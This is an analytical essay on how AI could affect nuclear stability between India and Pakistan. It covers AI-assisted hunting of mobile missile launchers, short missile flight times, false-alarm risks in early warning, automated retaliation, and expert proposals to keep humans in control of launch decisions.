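Clary and Narang made their full case in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (*International Security*, winter 2018/19). India threatens massive retaliation even if Pakistan uses only one small nuclear weapon against Indian troops. Many people doubt that an Indian prime minister would kill millions of Pakistani civilians in reply. A limited reply would leave Pakistan able to respond with its long-range missiles. Clary and Narang think some Indian policymakers therefore want a third option, destroying the long-range weapons, perhaps several dozen of them. India could leave short-range missiles such as the Nasr until later, because they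 could not easily reach major Indian cities.

Part of their evidence is what former officials have said. In 2019 B. S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, defended first use against an unpredictable enemy and wrote that it would require surveillance that was "real time, day and night, all-weather". The rest is about India's equipment and readiness. India had acquired more accurate missiles, better sensors and missile defences than a purely retaliatory force seemed to need. Indian officials and former officers also suggested in interviews that India could ready and release some of the weapons meant for Pakistan within seconds or minutes.

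Frank O'Donnell and Debalina Ghoshal described similar pressures in 2019: weaker elite support for no first use, air force planning that was moving towards counterforce, weapons scientists publicly offering battlefield nuclear weapons, and unclear plans for missile defence. They thought India still had a choice and would do better to keep its policy of minimum deterrence. In *India's nuclear counter-revolution*, O'Donnell examines the crisis of February and March 2019 and finds India increasingly willing to escalate deliberately against a nuclear-armed rival. That finding doesn't show whether India could find a launcher, but a government that accepts more risk might attempt a strike with a lower chance of success.

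Neither pair of authors says India can disarm Pakistan. Clary and Narang imagine an Indian strike that destroys 90 per cent of Pakistan's long-range weapons and leaves perhaps five missiles. India's missile defences would have to stop all five, which they were nowhere near able to do in 2019. India's defence research agency had claimed a 99.8 per cent chance of interception, but Clary and Narang do not believe that figure. They conclude that India "almost certainly" could not carry out such a strike at the time and might never be able to.

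They expected India to need nuclear weapons to destroy Pakistan's missiles, partly because it would need so many conventional ones, and partly because a nuclear blast could destroy a launcher even if India didn't know exactly where it was. Vijay Shankar, another former commander of the nuclear forces, thought conventional weapons would be enough. If AI helped India locate launchers more precisely, it could rely more on conventional missiles, which its no-first-use promise does not cover. That would make the attack Sial fears easier for an Indian leader to order, even if it was no more likely to disarm Pakistan.

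### The Indian rebuttals

In *Perceptions of India's Nuclear Capability Buildup* (The Diplomat, 2019), Manpreet Sethi answered both pairs of authors. She pointed out that no serving official had announced a change and that Prime Minister Modi had reaffirmed no first use in late 2018. She also argued, as she later did about AI, that India could not count on escaping retaliation, because a disarming attack "can still not be guaranteed".

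The former officials' statements may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Clary and Narang rely heavily on Shivshankar Menon, India's former national security adviser, who wrote that the country's doctrine was more flexible than people thought. But the Stimson Center quotes another passage in which Menon wants India to treat nuclear weapons as "political instruments" for deterring nuclear attack and coercion, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to fight and win a nuclear war.

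The hardware can have other explanations too. A reviewer for South Asian Voices objects that missiles are becoming more accurate everywhere, and that Indian scientists have a history of starting ambitious weapons projects the armed forces had not asked for. Clary and Narang reply that a poor country would not keep paying for such weapons without a purpose. The reviewer's examples show that Indian scientists can start projects this way, but they mostly date from the 1960s and 1970s and don't establish that these weapons began like that.

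When India had about 100 to 110 warheads, an analyst writing for ORF calculated how many it would need for a disarming strike on Pakistan. A surprise attack on missile garrisons, air bases, headquarters and nuclear facilities would involve at least 30 targets. With two warheads for each target and 30 in reserve, India would need 90, leaving very few for China. India now has about 190 warheads, so the same attack would leave about 100. India would probably have more targets to hit now, but the shortage of warheads is a weaker argument against such a strike than it was.

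The analyst's other argument has held up better. A strike on garrisons works only if Pakistan's missiles are still inside them. Menon and Nagal were discussing a strike during a crisis, when Pakistan would be on alert and might already have moved its launchers. The analyst thought India would then hit no more than a handful of weapons, even with a larger arsenal than Pakistan's. Using AI to watch the gates of known bases would therefore be much easier than using it to search the country after the launchers have left, and India would gain the most from AI if it attacked very early.

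Joy Mitra, also writing for ORF, argues that a pre-emptive strike could still become rational if Indian leaders thought Pakistani nuclear use was imminent, because destroying some of the weapons would limit the damage. Leaders could then decide to strike without being confident of destroying every missile if they believed that waiting was worse, and a mistaken AI assessment could contribute to that belief.

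### An illustration with 100 launchers

A simple calculation shows how difficult a complete disarming strike would be, though its numbers are not estimates of what India can do. Suppose Pakistan has 100 launchers with one missile each (SIPRI estimates 126 launchers), and India has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, regardless of what happens to the others.

On average, five of the 100 launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying them all, India would need a 99.3 per cent chance of destroying each launcher.

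Missile defence improves these odds. If Indian interceptors stopped 80 per cent of the surviving missiles, one would get through on average, and the chance that none did would rise to about 37 per cent. The South Asian Voices reviewer thought India's own system might stop one or two missiles but not several salvos. Clary and Narang rate India's Russian-made S-400 much more highly.

The assumption of independence may be badly wrong. Pakistan's launchers share communications, procedures and training, so one discovery might expose many of them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that India has secretly broken into the network that directs the launchers and can destroy every one, and that otherwise it destroys each with a probability of 93.75 per cent. India still destroys 95 of the 100 launchers on average, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now about 20 per cent, more than 30 times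 as high as before.

Shared failures can also help Pakistan. If India used the same image-recognition model everywhere, a decoy or camouflage net that worked against it at one site could work at the others. India might believe it had a 95 per cent chance of hitting each launcher and then miss most of them.

An Indian leader who expected five nuclear missiles in reply would have a very strong reason not to attack. But Pakistani leaders could not know India's real chance of success or rule out an undiscovered leak. If they waited and India struck, they would have about five missiles left in this example, and India might intercept some of those. Sethi cites a 2018 warning from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that AI may destabilise deterrence by working just well enough to increase uncertainty.

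This fear gives Pakistan a reason to disperse early and raise its readiness, as Sial predicted, but not to fire first, because that would bring on the Indian retaliation it wants to avoid. India might see the dispersal and higher readiness as preparations for an attack and feel pressure to strike before they were complete. Clary and Narang warn that each side could come to believe that going second was too dangerous, possibly before India had a workable ability to disarm Pakistan.

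### How Pakistan could respond, and what it would cost

Pakistan has several fairly cheap ways to make India's task harder, and decoys are among the cheapest. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Aircrews thought they had destroyed about 80, but they probably destroyed none, having mistaken decoys and fuel trucks for launchers. Modern sensors and software should do better than those crews, but they would still need to learn to tell a real launcher from a good decoy, and Pakistan controls which of the two India sees in peacetime.

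Pakistan has also dug underground storage sites. One of these might hold dozens of launchers or none, and India would have to use warheads on it without knowing which. Aircraft can scatter as well. Clary and Narang found that Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft normally used only four airfields, but that at least 35 Pakistani runways were long enough for them and one type might be able to use another 43. India might need nearly 100 warheads to be confident of destroying them all.

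AI could help India find dispersed launchers by detecting the convoys they travel in. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) describes the guards and separate warhead crew, with their own vehicles and radios, that would normally accompany a launcher carrying a nuclear weapon. Drones, satellites, hacked security cameras and intercepted messages could all reveal such a convoy, and AI is well suited to combining these clues. If Pakistan cut the escort and the radio traffic, the launcher would be harder to find but also less well guarded and harder for commanders to reach.

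Sea-based missiles would not depend on roads. On 30 April 2026, Pakistan commissioned the first of eight Hangor-class submarines, according to South Asian Voices. These submarines could eventually carry the Babur-3 cruise missile, but its range is so short that a submarine would have to leave Pakistani waters to threaten a major Indian city. Clary and Narang add that only a few boats would be at sea in peacetime. India could have reason to attack the others in port early in a war, and it could treat them as ordinary military targets because they also have conventional roles.

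All of these measures strain central control. If Pakistan stores its warheads in parts at several sites, as a former official has said, it would have to assemble many of them before dispersal could protect them. More officers would then hold complete weapons in more places, in a country where militants have attacked military bases. Clary and Narang worry about theft, and about the navy taking charge of nuclear weapons before it is ready. Leaders would also have to choose between contacting the launchers often, which could reveal their locations, and going long periods without contact, when a change of orders might not arrive. If they feared losing contact, they might give local commanders authority to fire, which would make the arsenal harder to disarm but an unauthorised launch more likely.

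So far Pakistan seems to have put more effort into making its nuclear forces survivable than into enlarging them. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026), a Pakistani view of deterrence after the May 2025 crisis, describes the country's modernisation as "less about a bigger arsenal" than about survivability, backup systems and second-strike credibility. The warhead counts are consistent with this. Clary and Narang cited estimates that Pakistan might have as many as 250 warheads by 2025, but SIPRI put the figure for January 2026 at about 170. Fear of Indian counterforce has not yet produced the arms race in warheads that Clary and Narang expected, though it may have influenced what Pakistan builds and how it deploys its forces.

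### What evidence would settle the question

The best evidence would come from realistic trials. India could hide some of its own launchers among decoys and civilian traffic, and have a separate team look for them with the sensors India would have in a war. It would need to measure how long the team could follow each launcher, how often the team mistook something else for one, and how much time passed between a sighting and a simulated strike. India would also need to estimate how many of its drones Pakistan would shoot down.

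Pakistan's planners have the rest of the evidence. They know, or could find out, how quickly launchers leave their garrisons, how often they move, how much their crews use radios and whether they reuse hiding places. Finding a force that moved every hour would be a very different problem from finding one that drove to a prepared site and stayed there for days.

Neither government has much reason to publish evidence on whether India can find Pakistan's launchers. If India revealed how it found them, Pakistan would change the habit that gave them away. To prove that its launchers could survive, Pakistan might have to reveal how it hid them. Each may also prefer to leave the other unsure. The Indian Army's claim of 94 per cent accuracy in May 2025 concerned conventional equipment near the border, so it does not show whether India could find nuclear launchers.

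Outsiders can still narrow the plausible answers. They can calculate gaps in satellite coverage from public orbits, as MacDonald did for radar satellites in simulations, and test image software on photographs of known launchers and decoys. They can also watch what India buys, because a large fleet of radar satellites, or many drones able to survive over Pakistan, would be better evidence that it can track launchers than announcements about AI.

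## What short flight times mean for AI-assisted warning and automated launch

Experts disagree about what AI could do once a missile is in the air. Some expect it to give leaders faster and more reliable warning, while others fear false warnings that nobody would have time to check. Both views depend on how long a missile takes to arrive.

### How long a missile takes

In *Early Warning in South Asia*, the physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) give the most detailed public estimates of missile flight times between military bases and cities in India and Pakistan. A ballistic missile burns its fuel for a minute or two, coasts along a high arc and then falls back through the atmosphere. Over short distances, the coasting time is roughly the square root of 2d/g, where d is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The physicists add a minute for the burn and another for re-entry.

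| From | To | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargodha air base, Pakistan | New Delhi | 581 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra air base, India | Lahore | 608 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra air base, India | Karachi | 1,128 km | 10 minutes |
| Sargodha air base, Pakistan | Mumbai | 1,470 km | 11 minutes |
| An air base near Karachi | Thiruvananthapuram, southern India | 2,000 km | 13 minutes |

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Sargodha to New Delhi is only about 7 per cent of that distance, but the flight takes more than a quarter as long, because flight time grows with the square root of the distance.

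An attacker could shorten the flight time by firing on a lower, flatter path. In a computer simulation by Mian and colleagues, a missile that never rose above 54 km covered 611 km in just over five minutes. The same missile could have flown 1,082 km on its most efficient path, so the attacker gives up a lot of range to save three minutes.

Other estimates for the two capitals are similar. NTI, a US research group, gives about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and less than six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad. A CISS blog post puts the flight time between the two countries at under three minutes. That is plausible for a battlefield missile such as the Nasr, which would coast for about two minutes over its full 70 km range, but much too short for a ballistic missile fired at either capital from the bases above.

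According to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, a BrahMos cruise missile from northern or central India would reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles would need ten to fifteen minutes to reach India. The longer flight does not guarantee a longer warning, because cruise missiles are harder to track than ballistic ones, as South Asian Voices' *Launching an Expanded Missile Flight Test Notification Regime* points out.

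The United States and the Soviet Union did not always have 30 minutes either. NTI notes that a submarine close to the American coast could have cut the time to about ten. That was their worst case, whereas even an ordinary land-based missile would reach New Delhi or Lahore in less than ten minutes.

### Where the minutes go

Leaders have only part of a missile's flight time to decide how to respond, because the missile must first be detected and tracked. For an attack on New Delhi, Mian and colleagues assumed a radar at Ambala, north of the city, of the type India had bought from Israel. The curve of the Earth would hide a low-flying missile launched from Sargodha from the radar for the first 87 seconds. The radar would then need about 20 seconds of tracking to determine where the missile was heading, so the warning could begin about 110 seconds after launch.

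Satellites that detect a rocket's heat could give the alarm half a minute to a minute earlier, once the missile had climbed above the clouds. Neither country had such satellites in 2003. Topychkanov wrote in 2020 that India was following China towards space-based early warning, but the Indian satellite he cites was built to track enemy radars, not to detect missile launches.

The later steps involve people as well as sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan treats monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces as separate tasks. AI can help most with monitoring. The table uses American timings that Mian and colleagues took from interviews with former warning officers, and assumes that reaching the prime minister takes one minute.

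| Step | Time | What AI could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | 110 seconds | Recognise a missile from fewer radar readings | See beyond the horizon |
| Assess the warning | 3 minutes | Compare it with past launches and check for faulty sensors | Know why somebody fired |
| Reach the leader | 1 minute | Send an alert and a summary at once | Make sure the leader is awake and near a secure line |
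| Decide | Whatever is left | Set out the options | Take responsibility for choosing one |
| Send the order | 2 minutes | Find a communication link that still works | Safely skip the checks against an unauthorised launch |

These steps take seven minutes and 50 seconds, not counting the decision. If a missile took eight minutes to arrive, an Indian prime minister would have ten seconds to decide how to respond. If AI cut the assessment from three minutes to 30 seconds, the prime minister would have two minutes and 40 seconds, an improvement but still very little time.

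The same saving would not help against a missile with a five-minute flight. The other steps would still take five minutes and 20 seconds, so the missile would land before the order went out even if leaders took no time to decide. On the 13-minute flight to Thiruvananthapuram, leaders would have about five minutes to decide without AI and seven and a half with it. AI would therefore make the most difference in a fairly narrow band of flights lasting around eight minutes, and only if its assessment was good enough for people to rely on without repeating it.

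All of this assumes that everything goes smoothly. In 1980, American officers took eight minutes to establish that a warning was false, when their procedures allowed three. A missile's ordinary flight from Sargodha to New Delhi also takes eight minutes. NTI thinks it "extremely unlikely" that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile did.

Mian and colleagues conclude that on the shortest missile flights, leaders could only carry out a response chosen in advance. Human control may then do little to prevent a mistake, because a prime minister who has ten seconds to approve a prepared plan formally controls the decision but has no real chance to question the warning. AI could create the same problem if planners used the minutes it saved to add options or wait for one more sensor, leaving the leader with no more time than before.

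### Would AI reduce false alarms?

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, makes the optimistic case for AI-assisted warning in the United States. In 2024, the American defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it was a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or detect a failing sensor. Agahi accepts that such software would be better at identifying a launch than the intention behind it.

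Topychkanov expects a high risk of false alarms in South Asia, at least at first, because surveillance, warning and missile-defence systems there are immature. He fears that, because the rivals are so close together, a government might believe a false alarm and use its nuclear weapons first.

Agahi and Topychkanov are describing different systems. The United States has had warning satellites watching for launches since the early 1970s, so its engineers have a great deal of data for training and testing software. India and Pakistan would have far less, especially on the low, fast flights that matter most. Nor could they simply copy a finished American system. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that putting AI into nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon for now. Neither Agahi nor Topychkanov gives a measured false-alarm rate for any AI warning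 system. But given what is known about the two countries' sensors and data, Topychkanov's fear is the better guide to the first years of such a system in South Asia.

Older systems gave many false alarms. From 1977 to 1984, American sensors produced an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year, and about 5 per cent of them needed further analysis. Flocks of birds and odd weather can cause false alarms in radar systems, as can sunlight reflecting off clouds or snow in satellite systems.

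A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why false alarms matter so much. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is 1 in 100,000, the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours without an attack. Over ten million hours, the system would detect 99 of about 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

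If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, 99 of 199 alarms would be real, or about 50 per cent. Even after such a large improvement, a leader who launched in response to an alarm would have about a one-in-two chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Detecting every attack instead of 99 per cent of them would hardly change either figure.

The assumed risk of attack is also far too high for peacetime, since it implies an attack about every 11 years. If the risk were 1 in 10 million an hour, or about one attack in 1,100 years, only 0.1 per cent of the original system's alarms would be real, compared with 1 per cent of the better system's. In a severe crisis, when the risk might be 1 in 1,000 an hour, 91 per cent of the original system's alarms would be real. But a crisis also brings more drones, jamming and missile movements. If these made false alarms ten times more common, the share of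 real alarms would fall to about 50 per cent.

How far an alarm should be believed depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, which radar cannot measure. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose case Kritika Roy recalled, relied on such a judgement when he dismissed the warning of 26 September 1983 and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles.

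Better software might have spared Petrov the choice by recognising the false signal. But his reasoning would be less safe in South Asia, where a handful of missiles could be a serious attempt to kill the other side's leaders. An officer there would also have much less time to look for confirmation.

Software can also reinforce leaders' suspicions. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. An Indian or Pakistani program that learned mainly from its own side's intelligence reports could be biased in the same way.

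Adding a second kind of sensor helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. In January 1968, an American B-52 bomber crashed near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there so that, if contact with the radar was lost, its crew could confirm that nobody had attacked it. If the crash had damaged the radar, contact with both would have been lost at once, and the accident would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. AI that merges radar and satellite data could create a similar weakness, because one software error would affect both.

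### The missile that India fired by accident

The BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan on 9 March 2022 tested how people respond to a missile they cannot explain. Pakistan's military said its air defence centre detected the missile over India, saw it turn towards Pakistan and tracked it until it crashed near Mian Channu about seven minutes later. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

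Pakistan did not retaliate. Its military announced the intrusion the next day, and on 11 March India admitted the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and in August the government dismissed three of them.

Pakistan could not have learned any of this in seven minutes. It helped that Pakistan did not have to decide how to respond before the missile landed. After the crash, Pakistani officers could see that no explosion or second missile had followed, and they had time to study the wreckage and wait for India to explain. AI might have identified the missile as a BrahMos within seconds, but the flight path could not have shown that the launch was an accident. A prompt call from India would have helped much more than AI, but India did not make one.

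The case is only partly reassuring. It involved a single missile in peacetime, and nobody outside Pakistan's command knows what its officers considered doing. If the same accident had happened on the last night of the May 2025 fighting, the missile would have arrived among real Indian strikes, and waiting would have been much harder to justify.

### Would either country fire on a warning?

A strong objection to the concern about short flight times is that no public evidence shows that India or Pakistan plans to launch on warning. India's doctrine lets it wait hours or days before retaliating, if enough of its weapons survive. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons in response to an invasion, which would also unfold over hours and days. On this view, both countries would gain more from weapons that can survive an attack than from faster warning.

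Mian and colleagues largely agree. They argue that if a country intends to absorb an attack before deciding what to do, a warning gives its leaders no useful information. A year later, *When early warning is no warning* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2004) concluded that early warning systems have "no significant utility" in South Asia and make accidental nuclear war more likely.

That goes slightly too far. Even a few minutes' warning could allow a leader to reach a shelter or a pilot to take off, and neither action would kill anyone if the alarm was false. Missile defence could also use the warning, and Mian and colleagues themselves note that interceptors without nuclear warheads could fire automatically. AI would be fairly useful here, because wasting an interceptor is a much less serious mistake than launching a nuclear weapon, although an interceptor launch might still alarm India's neighbours.

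The greater concern is that a country's plans could change once it had a warning system. Mian and colleagues argue that organisations with such a system tend to look for ways to act on it, and may drift towards launching on warning. The practical obstacles are also shrinking as India puts missiles in canisters and sends submarines on patrol. Saima Aman Sial thinks Pakistan needs better warning and faster decisions, but does not say how it would use the time saved.

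The objection also does not rule out Topychkanov's fear, which includes false reports about an attack that has not begun. Software might wrongly indicate that the other side was preparing its missiles, and leaders might strike first even if they had never adopted launch on warning. AI is better suited to this earlier warning, since preparations can take hours or days, which gives analysts time to recheck a photograph. But the reports are also easier to misread, because launchers leave their garrisons both to hide and to attack.

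### Could fear of losing its leaders make a state automate retaliation?

Very short warning could also allow what strategists call a decapitation strike, in which a missile kills the prime minister and senior commanders before they can order retaliation. An enemy able to do this might hope to escape retaliation altogether. One possible answer is to arrange for retaliation to happen without the leaders.

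The Soviet Union did something close to this with its Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz, two American political scientists, explain that once officials had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not then communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Sial calls the system "fully automated", but on this account a person still made the final choice.

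Dead Hand had two advantages over launch on warning. It reacted to explosions, so a flock of birds on a radar screen could not set it off, and leaders who trusted it would have had less reason to launch in a hurry, because they could expect retaliation even if they died. But after a single accidental explosion and a communications failure, the officer in the bunker might have believed that a war had begun.

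*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) gives three reasons why a state might automate nuclear launch today. The state might fear decapitation by a stronger nuclear power. It might fear that AI would make conventional war so fast that it would lose before its leaders could respond. Or it might be losing a conventional war and want to make its nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz had Russia in mind, but Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker than India's, has grounds for all three concerns. India's strike on Nur Khan air base in May 2025 may have increased Pakistan's fear of decapitation.

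Short flight times leave leaders little time to decide how to respond. Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton University, said in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) that when time is extremely short, military planners "may face stronger incentives to rely on AI".

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the third reason with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had issued a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read that Russia had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO made such an attack. People would carry out the threat in one version, and an AI system would do so automatically in the other. Members of the public saw one version, chosen at random, while members of parliament (MPs) saw both.

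| Did automation... | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) |
| make people less willing to defy Russia? | Yes | No statistically significant difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
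| make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by about 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2 against 26.3 per cent) |

The second survey was a harder test, because Schwartz and Horowitz had removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because they thought an automated threat no more likely than a non-automated one to end in nuclear use but were more inclined to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They describe the effects as "meaningful but modest".

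They also compare the invasion in their scenario to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and, in their account, hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back and the attempt failed. An automated threat might have worried India more, but a survey of Britons about Russia is weak evidence for that, because Indian leaders have decades of experience with Pakistani nuclear threats and would be defending territory they regard as their own.

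Pakistan would also have to convince India that the system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would be very reluctant to show its enemy the computer code, and that it could gain by bluffing about having such a system. They think the claim would be more believable from an autocratic government known to distrust its own military. Pakistan doesn't fit this description well, because its army runs the nuclear forces and would be giving its own power to the machine.

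The surveys measured how people respond to a threat. They did not test whether fear of decapitation would lead a government to automate its retaliation. The best evidence on that question is still the single Soviet case and the judgement of people who study India and Pakistan.

South Asia specialists, including Sial on Pakistan and Patil and Rawat on India, mostly do not expect automated launch, at least in the near future. Topychkanov likewise saw no decisive role for fully automated nuclear command in China, India or Pakistan, though he based this on the state of their research in 2020. These are outsiders' forecasts and do not bind any government. They are still believable because India and Pakistan have both worked hard to prevent unauthorised launches. Sial describes a Pakistani system in which the commanders who hold the missiles do not hold the warheads.

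A frightened government can also take less drastic steps, such as naming successors and keeping them away from the capital. India said in 2003 that it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation. A government can also let senior officers launch if the leadership is dead, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. For Pakistan, this would be a much smaller step than building a Dead Hand, and it would keep the decision inside the army. But it would also let more people start a nuclear war, and an officer who had lost contact with Islamabad might have little information beyond a warning system's last report.

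## What the experts recommend

The analysts disagree about which danger is greatest, but their proposals overlap a good deal. Nearly all want humans to keep making the decision to launch, and most want India and Pakistan to be able to communicate more easily in a crisis. The proposals differ mainly in how much cooperation they require. A single government could carry out some alone, others require an understanding between India and Pakistan, and the most ambitious require China's participation or an international treaty.

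Two Sri Lankan contributors to Topychkanov's 2020 volume make the most ambitious recommendations. Malinda Meegoda, a researcher in Colombo, wants China, India and Pakistan to build confidence through a three-way process. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer who coordinates the Sri Lankan campaign against "killer robots", wants an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control.

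| Author | Proposal | Risk addressed | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and Rawat | Fail-safe measures, threat categories and simulations | Leaders misjudge an attack on their command system | One state |
| Sethi | Disconnect launch systems from warning and advice software | An error or intruder reaches the launch system | One state |
| Khan | "Pause-and-verify" rule for air defences | A false radar picture leads to retaliation | One state |
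| Khan | Public statements that people control nuclear launch | Fear of automated launch | One state, preferably both |
| Khan | Drone-incident channel | Confusion about who sent a drone, and why | India and Pakistan |
| Khan, Sethi | No cyberattacks on nuclear command | Leaders lose contact or receive false data | India and Pakistan |
| Sial | Crisis protocols for AI | False information and false alarms | India and Pakistan |
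| Topychkanov | Talks on nuclear doctrine and military AI | Each side misreads the other's capabilities | India and Pakistan, preferably with China |
| Meegoda | Risk-reduction centres and an incidents-at-sea agreement | Accidents and misread signals | India, Pakistan and China |
| Kumaraguru | Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Machines decide whom to kill | International treaty |

### What one country could do alone

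Patil and Rawat want each nuclear-armed state to start by classifying the attacks its command system might suffer. If a cyberattack disabled the software that combines India's radar data, for example, the attack might be part of a conventional campaign or the start of a nuclear first strike. Patil and Rawat also propose "decision matrices" that take account of how the AI would work both normally and under attack. Leaders could then rehearse both situations in simulations.

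These steps would be cheap, but the categories would help only if officers could tell which kind of attack they were facing. A simulation could test this by giving two teams the same radar failure from different causes and checking whether either team could identify the cause. If neither could, India would know not to rely on the distinction in a crisis.

Patil and Rawat call their safeguards "failsafe" measures and think they could reassure a rival, much as a no-first-use policy or a moratorium on nuclear tests does. Other countries can detect a nuclear test with seismic sensors, but a promise about software inside a command bunker would be as impossible to check as a promise about first use. The better argument for the measures is that they would make an accident less likely whether or not Pakistan believed in them.

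Sethi recommends seven steps for all nuclear-armed states. The most concrete is an air gap, meaning no electronic connection between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. A faulty warning program could then not send anything to a missile, though it could still mislead the person giving the order. Air gaps can also be breached, as when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 even though their control systems were not connected to the internet.

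Sethi would also prohibit autonomous weapons for delivering nuclear warheads and give people more chances to intervene and slow things down. Her proposed ban on AI that could maliciously alter data in nuclear command systems would be hard to apply, because software that finds weaknesses in India's own networks could also find them in Pakistan's. She concedes that nobody could verify these commitments. She argues that states should adopt them anyway, unilaterally if necessary, and with some openness, because no nuclear-armed state gains from a rival that fears losing its weapons.

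Neither India nor Pakistan has shown any support for automated launch, so Khan's proposed statements on launch authority would be easy to make but would change little. Sethi's version is more useful because it would also keep people responsible for decision support and communications, which either country is more likely to automate.

### One drone incident under Khan's proposals

Suppose that one night during a crisis, an Indian air-defence unit in Punjab detects 12 small objects crossing the border from Pakistan. Its software labels them an armed swarm. In fact, three are unarmed Pakistani surveillance drones that have lost contact with their operators, and the other nine are false radar tracks caused by jamming.

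The unit fires at the objects over Indian territory. Meanwhile, the software estimates where they took off and adds that site and a nearby Pakistani radar to its list of targets. A commander who trusted the software might order a strike on both. Pakistan, knowing only that it had lost three unarmed drones, would probably see the strike as an unprovoked attack on its air defences.

Khan's "pause-and-verify" rule would apply before that strike. It requires a second confirmation before an automated air-defence system can add targets during an ambiguous alert. The unit could keep shooting at drones overhead, but it could not add targets in Pakistan until, for example, a camera crew had confirmed the swarm. The crew would see three drones at most. The commander would have good reason to doubt the software, but would still not know why the drones had come.

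Khan's drone channel is meant to answer that question. An Indian officer could use a dedicated line to call a Pakistani counterpart, who could explain that three drones had lost contact and give their last known positions. India could compare those positions with its own radar tracks. After the incident, the two militaries would tell each other which systems had fired, which signals were false and what their crews had misidentified.

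The pause rule works only if the second sensor does not share the first one's fault. Commanders may also resist it, because waiting could increase losses in a real mass attack. But India has its own reasons to want such a rule. On 27 February 2019, during the air fighting that followed the Balakot strike, an Indian air-defence crew shot down an Indian helicopter near Srinagar, killing all six people on board and one person on the ground.

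The channel's main weakness is that officers can lie. Pakistan's military publicly denied the drone attack of 7 May 2025. On a private line, officers might admit what their spokesmen were denying in public, or they might use the call to stall. If an armed group had launched the drones, an honest Pakistani denial would sound the same as a false one. The attribution procedures Khan wants therefore matter at least as much as the line itself. The two militaries would need to agree in advance what evidence to exchange, such as radar tracks and photographs of wreckage.

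A call also does little good if one side still wants to strike. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports General Chauhan as saying that India had cleared the Pakistani air base at Sargodha for further strikes even after Pakistan made contact to seek talks. Chauhan said that delivering the final strike was a principle of India's strategy. India could have used a drone channel to explain that the munition had hit Kirana Hills by mistake, but it would have had to admit the weapon was there. Chauhan explained the incident publicly 15 months later.

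### What India and Pakistan have already agreed

Several of these proposals would extend agreements that India and Pakistan already have. In April 2025, after the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system. Pakistan replied that it could suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, but some of them continued to work.

| Agreement | Main commitment | Since May 2025 | What it leaves out |
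|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, nuclear facilities | Not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and to exchange lists of them every January | Exchanged lists on 1 January 2026 | Explicit limits on cyberattacks |
| 1991, military exercises and ships | To give notice of major exercises and keep warships apart | India invoked it in September 2026 | Specific rules for uncrewed vessels |
| 1991, airspace | To investigate accidental intrusions and tell the other air force the result | Both sides sent drones and missiles across the border in May 2025 | Specific rules for drones |
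| 1999, Lahore memorandum | To discuss nuclear doctrines and negotiate further agreements | No official talks on doctrine | Details, which it left to later talks |
| 2005, missile tests | To give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | No full public record of notices | Cruise missiles |
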